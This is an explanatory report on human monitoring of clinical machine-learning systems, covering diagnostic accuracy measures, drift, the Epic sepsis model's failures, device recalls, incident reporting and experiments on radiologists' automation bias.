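# Human monitoring of clinical machine-learning systems for anomalies and errors

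## What is being monitored, and how does a working diagnostic system go wrong?

A clinical machine-learning system is software that has learned from past patients' data to produce a diagnosis, risk score, priority or draft report for use in care. Hospitals use such systems to look for bleeding on head scans, move urgent cases up a radiologist's reading list and estimate which patients on a ward are likely to deteriorate. Human monitoring is the work that clinicians, engineers and safety staff do after installation to notice when outputs are wrong or have stopped arriving. Some of it happens one case at a time, when a radiologist looks at a scan and disagrees with the software. The rest is mostly counting outputs per week or errors per month to find changes that no single case would reveal.

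### The systems in use

Most of these systems work on images. Detection software marks a suspected finding on the scan, while triage software moves the patient up the queue without marking the scan. Other systems use laboratory results, vital signs and diagnoses from the electronic health record to estimate the probability that a patient will develop a condition such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or acute kidney injury. Generative systems, the newest group, draft reports for radiologists to edit.

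Some systems' outputs are easier for clinicians to check than others. A radiologist can immediately compare a flagged bleed with the image. A ward doctor who sees a 30% risk of kidney injury has nothing to compare it with, because the outcome is not yet known. A radiologist reviewing a draft report has to check many separate statements and spot, unaided, any finding the draft omits.

The fullest public count comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which lists the AI-enabled devices it has authorised for sale. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 on that list in September 2026. Radiology accounts for 1,230, or 76%, followed by cardiovascular medicine with 154 and neurology with 76. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, the agency authorised fewer than two such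 devices a year on average between 1995 and 2014, and 264 a year between 2023 and 2025. Published totals for the same date sometimes differ, partly because, according to MedTech Dive's tracker, the FDA compiles the list from product codes and device summaries, does not present it as exhaustive and sometimes adds older devices later.

The list also leaves out software that a hospital may well need to watch. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that Congress has exempted some decision-support software from device regulation. Among other conditions, the software must make recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for them. The number of products also doesn't show how many hospitals use them. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption in radiology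 as slow despite the number of tools on sale.

No generative device was on the list in September 2026. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company statement from November, concerns software that drafts radiology reports. The designation gives a product closer attention during review but does not permit the company to sell it. In August, the FDA (2026) was still asking the public how it should assess generative devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

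### One head scan, from scanner to report

Suppose a patient arrives in an emergency department confused after a fall. The doctor orders a CT scan of the head, and the hospital has software to detect bleeding inside the skull (intracranial haemorrhage). In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe the route that images take at Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group that has built 17 imaging systems and runs them more than 10,000 times a week in total. None of the 17 detects bleeding in the skull, but a head scan would pass through much the same stages.

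The scanner produces several series (stacks of slices showing the same head at different thicknesses or contrasts) and labels each in a standard format called DICOM. Movement or noise can visibly spoil the images. A new detector or an altered scanning protocol can also change them in ways that a radiologist would barely notice and that were absent from the model's training data.

Routing software then reads the labels and sends each series to the model that should process it. Renaming a series can break this step. At Mayo, a changed series description stopped MRI scans from reaching a model that maps nerve fibres, and the model's weekly run count fell to zero. Five radiology societies, in their joint statement *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, warn that routing should not rely on series names and labels, because the names vary too much and the labels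 are too often incomplete. They prefer image-recognition software that identifies the body part shown and whether the patient received contrast dye. This is probably more robust, but it adds another model that can be wrong. Some products let the user choose the series instead, but Korfiatis, Kline and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in the Radiology Workflow*, point out that users sometimes pick the wrong one.

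Next, a program that Cook and colleagues call the orchestration engine starts the model on a computing cluster, waits for it to finish and packs the result into a file that the hospital's image archive can store. The run may fail because the cluster runs out of memory or a required software package is missing. The result may also come late. The hospital system in *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* returned results in 2.8 minutes on average and in under five minutes 94.9% of the time, which its developers considered fast enough for nearly all non-emergency cases. In an emergency such as a suspected bleed, a radiologist may open the scan before the software has finished.

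The model can miss a faint bleed or mistake a calcium deposit for blood. Its output must also reach the right person in a form they understand. One new user at Mayo wanted results from a kidney-stone model but kept responding to those from a body-composition model, misled by the way the viewer listed them. In that viewer, responding to a result allows it to enter the patient's record.

The radiologist makes the final decision to accept, correct or reject the output, and writes the report. One risk at this stage is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when the evidence should have led a person to reject it. A correct output can also go unused. Korfiatis and colleagues imagine a lung-cancer screening scan on which software, run without being requested, finds heavy calcium deposits in the arteries of the heart. Someone has to check whether the finding is right and whether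 the patient is already being treated for it, and then reach a family doctor who may work outside the hospital.

### Measures of accuracy

Any judgement about accuracy needs a reference diagnosis, the best available statement of what the patient really had. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who do have the disease, and for a clinician looking at a flag it is the figure of most immediate interest. It depends on prevalence, the proportion of all scanned patients who have the disease:

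positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The table applies this to an imaginary bleed detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The detector reads 1,000 scans from an emergency department where 30% of scanned patients have a bleed, and 1,000 from a clinic where 5% do.

| Per 1,000 scans | 30% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
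|---|---|---|
| Patients with a bleed | 300 | 50 |
| Bleeds flagged | 270 | 45 |
| Bleeds missed | 30 | 5 |
| Patients without a bleed | 700 | 950 |
| False positives | 70 | 95 |
| All flags | 340 | 140 |
| Positive predictive value | 79% | 32% |
| Bleeds among unflagged patients | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

About four in five flags are right in the emergency department, but only one in three in the clinic. A radiologist who moved from the emergency department to the clinic might reasonably suspect that the software had broken. Overall accuracy, the share of all scans that the system gets right, is the same in both places, so it doesn't reflect this difference. It is also a poor measure for rare diseases, because at 5% prevalence, software that never flagged anybody would be 95% accurate.

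The same arithmetic applies to warnings about the software. Fang and colleagues tested alerts shown to radiologists when a bleed detector's output is uncertain. For scans the detector had marked clear, they found that the alerts helped modestly where bleeds were common, but where bleeds were rare, the unnecessary alerts often outweighed the benefit.

Systems that return a probability also need a measure of calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes. When a well-calibrated model gives patients a risk of 80%, about 80% of them have the event. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a model moved from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis to one where 20% do. If patients with sepsis look alike in both hospitals, and so do patients without it, the odds of sepsis at any given score are 2.25 times as high in the new hospital,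 because (0.20 ÷ 0.80) ÷ (0.10 ÷ 0.90) = 2.25. A patient with a score of 30% then has a real risk of about 49%. A patient whose real risk is 30% gets a score of only 16%, so a ward that acts at a score of 30% will miss that patient.

The model in this example still ranks patients correctly. This ability, called discrimination, is usually reported as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Because the AUC depends only on the ranking, it can hold steady while the predicted probabilities become inaccurate. Guan and colleagues cite a study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which this happened over nine years. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would have seen no problem.

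### Technical failures, silent failures and single errors

In a technical failure, the clinician gets no output because the image never reached the model or the program crashed. In a silent failure, the software runs normally and reports no error but produces something wrong or useless, such as an outline drawn around the wrong part of the image. Cook and colleagues describe these as technical successes, since the code did everything it was supposed to do. Automated checks on the computers catch crashes well, but in the Mayo team's experience, a person has to look at the output to catch silent failures.

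Technical failures can delay work, and some are hard to notice. When a Mayo model that outlines the arteries of the head and neck produced no output, specialists had to draw the outlines from scratch, and the median turnaround time rose from 19 minutes to 44. The specialists could at least see that the outlines were missing. On a reading list that marks only suspected bleeds, a scan the model never received looks the same as one it classified as clear.

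A wrong answer on one patient is also a different problem from a fall in overall accuracy, and evidence of one is weak evidence of the other. The detector in the table misses one bleed in ten even when it performs as its makers measured, so a single miss, however serious, does not show that anything has changed. If its sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, it would miss ten bleeds per 1,000 scans instead of five. Five radiologists sharing those scans would each see one extra miss, which they probably couldn't distinguish from bad luck. Someone reading the scan can catch an individual error, but someone has to add up the cases to detect the decline.

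Guan and colleagues use the word anomaly only for a single input that lies far outside the training data, such as an unreadable image or an extreme laboratory value. Such an input can produce a confident and badly wrong prediction without changing the system's average performance. They contrast these sudden failures with the gradual decline caused by drift.

### Drift

Drift is a change in the patients, the equipment or the link between findings and disease after a system is installed. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes how an expert group at the UK's medicines and devices regulator classified the forms and causes of drift. The paper uses X for the inputs, such as pixel values or blood results, and y for the diagnosis the model is meant to predict.

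A change in the patient population alters P(X), the distribution of the inputs. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a hypothetical program that was trained on native English speakers from one region to detect early signs of Alzheimer's disease in speech. Once the whole country uses it, it begins to flag healthy people with unfamiliar accents and dialects as impaired.

New or altered equipment can also change P(X), even if the patients stay the same. The group's example comes from a retrospective evaluation of a breast-screening system. A software update to the mammography machine subtly changed the images, and the share of women whom the system would have recalled for further tests tripled, although the model itself had not changed. This drift was sudden, since such an update changes every image from the day it is installed.

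The frequency of a disease, P(y), can also change. Pneumonia became far more common during the COVID-19 pandemic, so models trained on earlier patients were based on a frequency that was now too low. As in the table and the sepsis example, the same flag or score then indicates a different risk.

Finally, the meaning of a finding can change, which alters P(y|X), the probability of a diagnosis given the same inputs. If a medical body lowers the diabetes threshold for HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average sugar levels over recent months, some patients will count as diabetic even though their results haven't changed. A model that learned the old threshold will still classify them as non-diabetic.

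A single event can involve more than one kind of drift. After the mammography update, a given pixel brightness presumably no longer indicated quite the same tissue, so the link between image and disease had arguably changed along with the images. Rotalinti and colleagues caution that a fall in performance does not show which kind of drift caused it. Drift also does not always make a model less accurate. The Mayo team checks new scanner settings against the range in its development data, and may widen that range once the model has proved adequate on them. Statistical tests can show that the inputs have changed, but reference diagnoses are needed to determine whether accuracy has fallen.

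### What approval testing leaves open

For most authorised devices, the manufacturer had to show that the product was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which is a narrower question than how well it works. Of the 1,614 devices in Mesko's count, 1,553 came through this route, called 510(k). According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA compares the products' intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing. It does not generally require a new clinical trial.

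In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a review in PLOS Digital Health, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. Three of the 1,059 radiology devices had such a trial. Of the 34 devices, twelve had posted results, twelve had a peer-reviewed publication, and three had a trial whose main measure was an outcome such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Most of the 34 trials measured diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for benefit, and only nine reported results for any subgroup of patients.

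These figures are probably somewhat too low, because the reviewers found trials through links in the FDA's own summaries, some of which they could not open in full, and did not search systematically for unregistered studies. Their label is also slightly inaccurate, since they class four of the 34 trials as retrospective. The review shows that a hospital buying one of the other 1,323 devices will seldom find public evidence, from a registered trial, of what the device does for patients, but it does not show that these devices work badly.

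Most manufacturers did test their products, usually on stored data. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices the FDA cleared up to 2023. Six were tested in a randomised trial. Among the 323 whose summaries gave a sample size, the median was 300. Manufacturers reported the demographic make-up of the people tested for only 31 of the 691 devices. For 22.8% of orthopaedic devices, manufacturers reported no clinical testing and relied on similarity to an earlier product, according to *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*.

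A sample of 300 at 5% prevalence contains 15 people with the disease, so each missed case changes the measured sensitivity by almost seven percentage points. A manufacturer can get a steadier estimate of sensitivity by including extra patients with the disease, but the proportion of flags that are correct in that study is not a reliable estimate of the proportion in a clinic with few cases.

Larger and better trials would narrow these gaps but not close them. A trial measures one version of the software on the participating hospitals' scanners and patients, and it does not test whether the buyer's routing rules send the right series to the model. The developers of the cloud-based system say they can easily connect a new scanner or site, but that a model running there without technical trouble may still be inaccurate. Abulibdeh and colleagues also note that the version under test may be obsolete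 by the time the results come in.

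## How have real failures come to light?

Few published accounts describe failures in installed systems. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four literature databases up to February 2026 for studies of clinical machine-learning systems after development, and found 18. Direct evidence from live use was limited and came mostly from radiology and from high-income countries. The review did not systematically cover regulators' databases or hospitals' own reports, so there are certainly more failures on record than these studies describe.

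The most detailed public account of a failure concerns a sepsis alert made by Epic Systems and used at the University of Michigan's hospital. Researchers there found that it missed most patients with sepsis, and nurses separately found that it produced more alerts than they could handle.

### An outside evaluation of the Epic sepsis model

Epic sells electronic health record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals installed. The model gives every patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert. Michigan chose 6 for its wards.

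Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores against 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis using federal surveillance criteria together with diagnosis codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). The AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, for a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of about 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would still have needed to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis.

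Doctors had already recognised many of those cases. Only 183 of the patients whom the model correctly flagged had not received antibiotics promptly. On that measure, staff might have learned something new from the alert in about one of every 38 alerted stays.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan study, explains the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team left out scores from patients whom the model flagged only after a clinician had acted. This matters because the model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's existing suspicion of infection could raise the score. Singh objected that Epic's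 analysis addressed a question of little use to a hospital, though he did not call the analysis wrong.

Researchers at a customer's hospital noticed the problem about three years after the release. They could have found it much sooner, because Michigan had roughly 240 sepsis cases a month, enough to estimate a sensitivity of one third to within about six percentage points. The only further delay would have been the wait for diagnosis codes. No one had compared the model's scores with outcomes before the alerts went live. A chart of alerts per week would probably not have helped, since a model that performs poorly from its first day shows no decline.

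### Michigan switches the alerts off

In the spring of 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported that sepsis alerts had risen to levels that "felt untenable", Singh says in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The committee that governed the hospital's clinical AI, which Singh chaired, turned off the alerts in April, between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

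*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter that Singh co-wrote, attributes the problem to drift. Before the pandemic, a fever in a hospital patient was a fairly good sign of bacterial sepsis. During the pandemic, it was often a sign of COVID-19, so the same inputs pointed to a different disease. On this account, the extra alerts were spurious.

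A later count of alerts makes the cause less certain. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021), Wong, Cao and colleagues collected scores from four health systems, including Michigan's, and aligned them by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case. They applied a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week beginning (days after first case) | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
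|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which kept relatively healthy patients at home and would by itself have raised the share of patients with alerts. But even if none of the missing patients would have had an alert, the share would have risen from 9% to only about 14%, not 21%. The rest of the rise could reflect sicker patients, misleading scores or both. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their data don't show that the model had become less accurate. The committee still had a reason to act, because even correct alerts are of little use if nurses can't respond to them, and the hospital's response to an alert might not suit COVID-19 patients.

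A simple chart might have revealed the problem sooner than the nurses did. The share of patients with an alert stayed at 9% or 10% in the nine weeks up to and including the week of the first case. A person checking it weekly would have seen a slight rise after two weeks and an obvious one after three. Michigan paused its alerts in the fourth week, so the chart might have saved two weeks or only a few days, though Michigan's own figures may have risen earlier or later than the average. The chart would have had to show the share of patients rather than the number of alerts, which hardly changed in the second week because the wards were emptying at the same time.

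The nurses noticed unnecessary alerts quickly because each one interrupted somebody. The evaluation of 2018–19 data indicates that two thirds of sepsis cases triggered no alert, but the nurses had no comparable way of noticing these patients. The case is well documented because Singh, who ran the committee that received the complaints and had a part in the switch-off, also studied the model and contributed to the letter and both 2021 studies. A hospital without such a person might have switched off the same alert without leaving a public record.

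### What has become of the model

Michigan later turned the original model back on. It triggered alerts there until the hospital moved to a second version in late 2024, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic had released this version in 2022. Unlike the original, it uses a large set of small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own patients' records.

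Wong, Currey and colleagues evaluated version 2 on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, and it did better at every site. It kept most of its accuracy when they counted only scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. But to detect 60% of cases, Michigan would need an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia would need one of 37, so a hospital can't safely copy another's threshold. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours.

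The figure of 60% is too high because the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour, when Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores if the patient has no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Including them lowers the sensitivity to about 42%.

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested version 2 before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hospitals ran it for five and a half months in 2024, storing the scores without showing them to clinicians. At one plausible threshold, it detected 82% of cases, and 11% of flagged patients had sepsis. When the team kept only scores from before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, which is often an early sign that the doctor suspects sepsis,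 the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The Michigan evaluation had found the same kind of weakness in the original version, but Mass General Brigham found it before any nurse had received an alert.

The original model remained in use after the published criticism. Epic told Wong, Currey and colleagues that, as of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used version 1, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2. Keeping version 1 isn't necessarily a mistake everywhere, because outside evaluations of it have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. But a hospital can't tell where it falls in that range without testing the model on its own patients, and Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without doing so.

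### Failures after a change in software or practice

Researchers have found other weaknesses by comparing results before and after a change in how a hospital works. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, collects several examples. One model predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory results and vital signs. Its accuracy dropped suddenly when the hospital switched its data software from CareVue to MetaVision, which recorded identical measurements slightly differently. Researchers found this in stored data, but a hospital running such a model would have known the date of the switch in advance and could have checked the model that week.

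Other failures have causes that no IT department schedules. A commercial system for recognising melanoma varied in specificity by up to 40% depending on whether the skin had surgical marker on it. Dermatologists and family doctors may well mark moles at different rates, so the system could perform differently for the two groups. A system for diagnosing cataracts in children scored above 98% in a pilot study and below 89% in a trial at several Chinese hospitals. Both problems came to light only through deliberate testing. A doctor using the melanoma system on one patient would see a single wrong answer, with nothing to connect it to the ink.

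Finlayson and colleagues therefore divide the work of noticing problems between clinicians and a hospital committee. Clinicians should report predictions that conflict with their own judgement and changes in practice that an IT department would miss, while the committee tracks changes in equipment, software and patients. They also want the committee to tell clinicians that it has received their reports and how it responded.

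### Recalls and adverse-event reports

A recall is a manufacturer's removal or correction of a product that breaks the rules the FDA enforces. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found recalls for 60 of them (6.3%). Some devices had more than one recall, and the total was 182. Manufacturers attributed 109 of these to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delay or loss of function. Most of the others involved physical or biochemical hazards, which can have little to do with a model's predictions. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

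Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance. This could be partly because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. After allowing for this, Lee and colleagues estimated that 3.4% of devices have a recall in the first year, another 3.1% over the next two years, and 1.7% over the two years after that. The risk still seems highest at the start, when hospitals are first using a product on their own patients and equipment.

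In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted only 43 recalled devices among 903 up to August 2024. Three months of new recalls would hardly explain the gap, so the way researchers match products to recalls probably affects the count. Manufacturers had recalled 12% of products that combine software with hardware but only 2% of software-only products. Many "AI recalls" may therefore concern the rest of the device rather than the model. Companies that sell only software may also correct errors in ordinary updates, which Lee and colleagues could not count unless the company labelled them as recalls.

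Both teams linked recalls to weak evidence before sale. Lee and colleagues estimated that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. Ren and colleagues found that 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study had a recall, compared with 2.6% of those with one. When they adjusted for hardware and other device features, the size of any such effect was very uncertain.

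The stated causes of recalls give little information about how the models failed. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined 162 recalls. Manufacturers attributed 42% of them to software design, compared with 7% for other devices cleared by the same route, and listed 23% as still under investigation. None of the 42 categories of cause refers to training data or drift. If a model failed because a hospital's patients had changed, any recall would probably be listed under software design.

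Ren and colleagues also searched for reports of problems in safety notices from 18 European countries and in MAUDE, the FDA's adverse-event database, which takes reports from manufacturers and health professionals. Problems with the software's operation affected 38 devices, problems with how people used the product affected 31, and wrong or unexpected outputs affected 26. For 18 devices, a report had too little information to classify the fault. But 826 of the 903 devices, or 91%, had no report in either source, including 22 of the 43 that were recalled. Since the researchers searched by the names of products and companies, they may have missed some reports.

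### Why silent failures rarely reach these databases

We can't conclude that 91% of devices work without trouble. The imaginary bleed detector in the previous section gets one scan in ten wrong, but none of those errors is a malfunction, because the software is performing as its maker promised. Correcting them is part of a radiologist's normal work of reading scans. If the software's sensitivity then falls, the extra misses look like the expected ones, so the radiologist has no error message to attach to a report and no obvious moment to write one.

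The person reporting must also know that a model was involved. A radiologist who opens a scan late may not realise that triage software left it at the bottom of the list. The FDA has no specific code for AI-enabled devices, as Chen and colleagues point out, so researchers have to search for them by name. Software that Congress has exempted from device regulation need not appear in the databases at all.

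Even a complete set of reports would not give an error rate, because nobody counts how often hospitals use each product. Ten reports are probably reassuring if the software has read a million scans, but not if it has read a thousand. Lee and colleagues report that 935,063 units were recalled for diagnostic and measurement errors, but a unit may have been used on one patient or many thousands. In their percentages, each device on the list counts equally, whether one hospital uses it or several hundred.

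### ECRI's reporting network

ECRI, a US non-profit that investigates the safety of medical technology, has taken reports of device problems from hospitals since 1972. In August 2026 it extended its reporting network to errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. ECRI asks for reports of incorrect outputs, including those caught before they reached a patient, and accepts reports about any AI tool used in care, whether or not the tool is a medical device. Clinicians don't have to show that anything broke, which removes one of the obstacles to reporting.

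The service is free and confidential. Clinical and engineering staff sort and investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they believe a device is hazardous, they notify the manufacturer and encourage it to correct the problem, according to ECRI's *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem*. They may also publish a warning to other hospitals, which could help when each has seen only one or two odd results. Reports had begun to arrive by mid-November, when ECRI's chief executive also announced an FDA contract to help develop ways of evaluating devices in use, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

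ECRI launched the extension with a survey of 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had seen an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported an error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small, and respondents most often encountered scribes, which write notes from recorded consultations, so the figures are not error rates for diagnostic systems. It is still striking that 35% were unsure, because most respondents' jobs involve knowing about such errors. Staff who notice an error may also not report it. ECRI's 2026 list of safety concerns, as summarised by HIT Consultant, includes a "culture of blame" that discourages health workers from reporting.

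### What each channel catches and misses

| Channel | Example | Tends to catch | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| User complaint | Michigan's nurses, within four weeks | Sudden changes that make work harder, such as a surge of alerts | Missed disease and gradual decline |
| Outside study | Epic sepsis model, about three years after release | Low accuracy, including missed cases and differences between hospitals | Anything that changes after the data end |
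| Incident report | ECRI's network, open to AI errors since August 2026 | Single errors that someone recognised, with details of how they happened | Errors that nobody recognised, and how common any error is |
| Recall | 60 of 950 devices | Faults in the product that the manufacturer can correct for every customer | Problems confined to one hospital, and exempt software |

In these cases, the faster source of evidence was less conclusive. The nurses' complaint took weeks and led straight to a decision, but it could not show whether the alerts were wrong. The evaluation could measure accuracy, but by the time it appeared, its newest data were well over a year old and the pandemic had changed the patient population. A silent trial like the one in Boston can reveal problems that exist at the outset without that delay, but not those that begin after the hospital has switched the system on.

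The channels also depend on one another. A manufacturer can hardly recall a product for errors that no customer has reported. It also has nothing to recall when the fault is local, as when Mayo's renamed scans stopped reaching a model although the product itself was working. Incident reports could bring together errors from many hospitals, but only after a clinician in each has recognised one.

A slow fall in sensitivity at a hospital with no research team could escape all four. Staff would get slightly fewer alerts, which nobody is likely to complain about, and some patients whose disease was missed would return weeks later or go to another hospital. Each case might lead to a review of the doctor's decision without anyone asking what the software had shown.

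## How often do clinicians notice that an output is wrong?

To measure how often clinicians notice a wrong output, researchers give them cases with a known diagnosis, show them some wrong outputs and count how many the clinicians reject. Hospital records can't provide this figure because errors that nobody notices aren't recorded. Some experiments use invented errors, and others use errors that a real system made.

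A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the software may have accepted the software's answer despite contrary evidence, which is automation bias, or may have made the same mistake independently. A study can distinguish the two only if the same doctors, or similar ones, also read the same cases without seeing the output.

### Invented errors on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that guides what doctors do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

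| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, gave the wrong rating on more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion. The experiment compares ratings of mammograms that had right suggestions with ratings of mammograms that had wrong ones, but it does not show how the radiologists would have rated the 12 with wrong suggestions if they had seen no suggestion. We therefore can't attribute the whole gap in accuracy to automation bias.

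*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced a diagnosis in every consultation, but the doctors saw it in only 140. The doctors' own first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion in 29 of the 51 consultations where they saw it (57%) and in 19 of the 47 where it was hidden (40%). After adjustment for doctor and case, the difference was 17 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 37, which includes no effect. Without the hidden suggestions for comparison, readers would have blamed the software for errors that the doctors mostly seem to have made by themselves.

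AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in Milan in which Filippo Pesapane's team had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The team shifted 30% of the AI software's recommendations by one category, so that the errors were plausible rather than obvious. Radiologists who saw a shifted recommendation before making their own rating followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36%). The rate was 42% in the least experienced group and 30% in the most experienced. Each group had only two members, so the difference could easily reflect the individuals rather than their experience.

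### Missed disease

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used real errors made by a commercial product. Ten readers from England's breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the software, then read them again with it six weeks later. The software had missed the cancer in 14 of the mammograms and had marked something suspicious in 14 from women without cancer. It was right about the other 32.

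A typical reader found ten of the 14 cancers that the software missed when working unaided, but only five or six when using the software, a fall in median sensitivity from 71% to 39%. This experiment is smaller than the 2023 one but is better evidence of automation bias, because it includes an unaided reading of the same cases. However, every reader worked unaided first and with the software second, so anything else that made them less inclined to recall women in the second round would also have lowered their sensitivity.

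An overall gain can hide a loss like this. The imaginary bleed detector misses 30 of the 300 bleeds in 1,000 emergency scans. Suppose, for illustration, that the mammography figures applied to it. A radiologist working alone would find about 21 of those 30, and one working with the detector would find about 12. The total number of bleeds found would still rise if the detector's flags helped the radiologist spot at least ten others that they would have overlooked. A hospital that measured only the total would see an improvement and would not learn that its radiologists had become worse at catching the detector's misses.

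### False findings

Taib and colleagues found that on the 14 mammograms the software had falsely marked, readers recalled fewer healthy women with the software than without it. Specificity rose from 21% to 39%, whereas automation bias would predict a fall. In one of these cases, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a region when working alone, but only two did so with the software, even though it displayed three false marks.

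Perhaps the readers inspected each mark, dismissed it and then worried less about the rest of the breast. Or they may have recalled fewer women whenever the software was on, which would explain both the missed cancers and the better specificity. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* found the same pattern in another set of mammograms with many cancers. With AI support, sensitivity fell by 7%, specificity rose by 28% and the time for two readings of an examination dropped from 21 seconds to 13.

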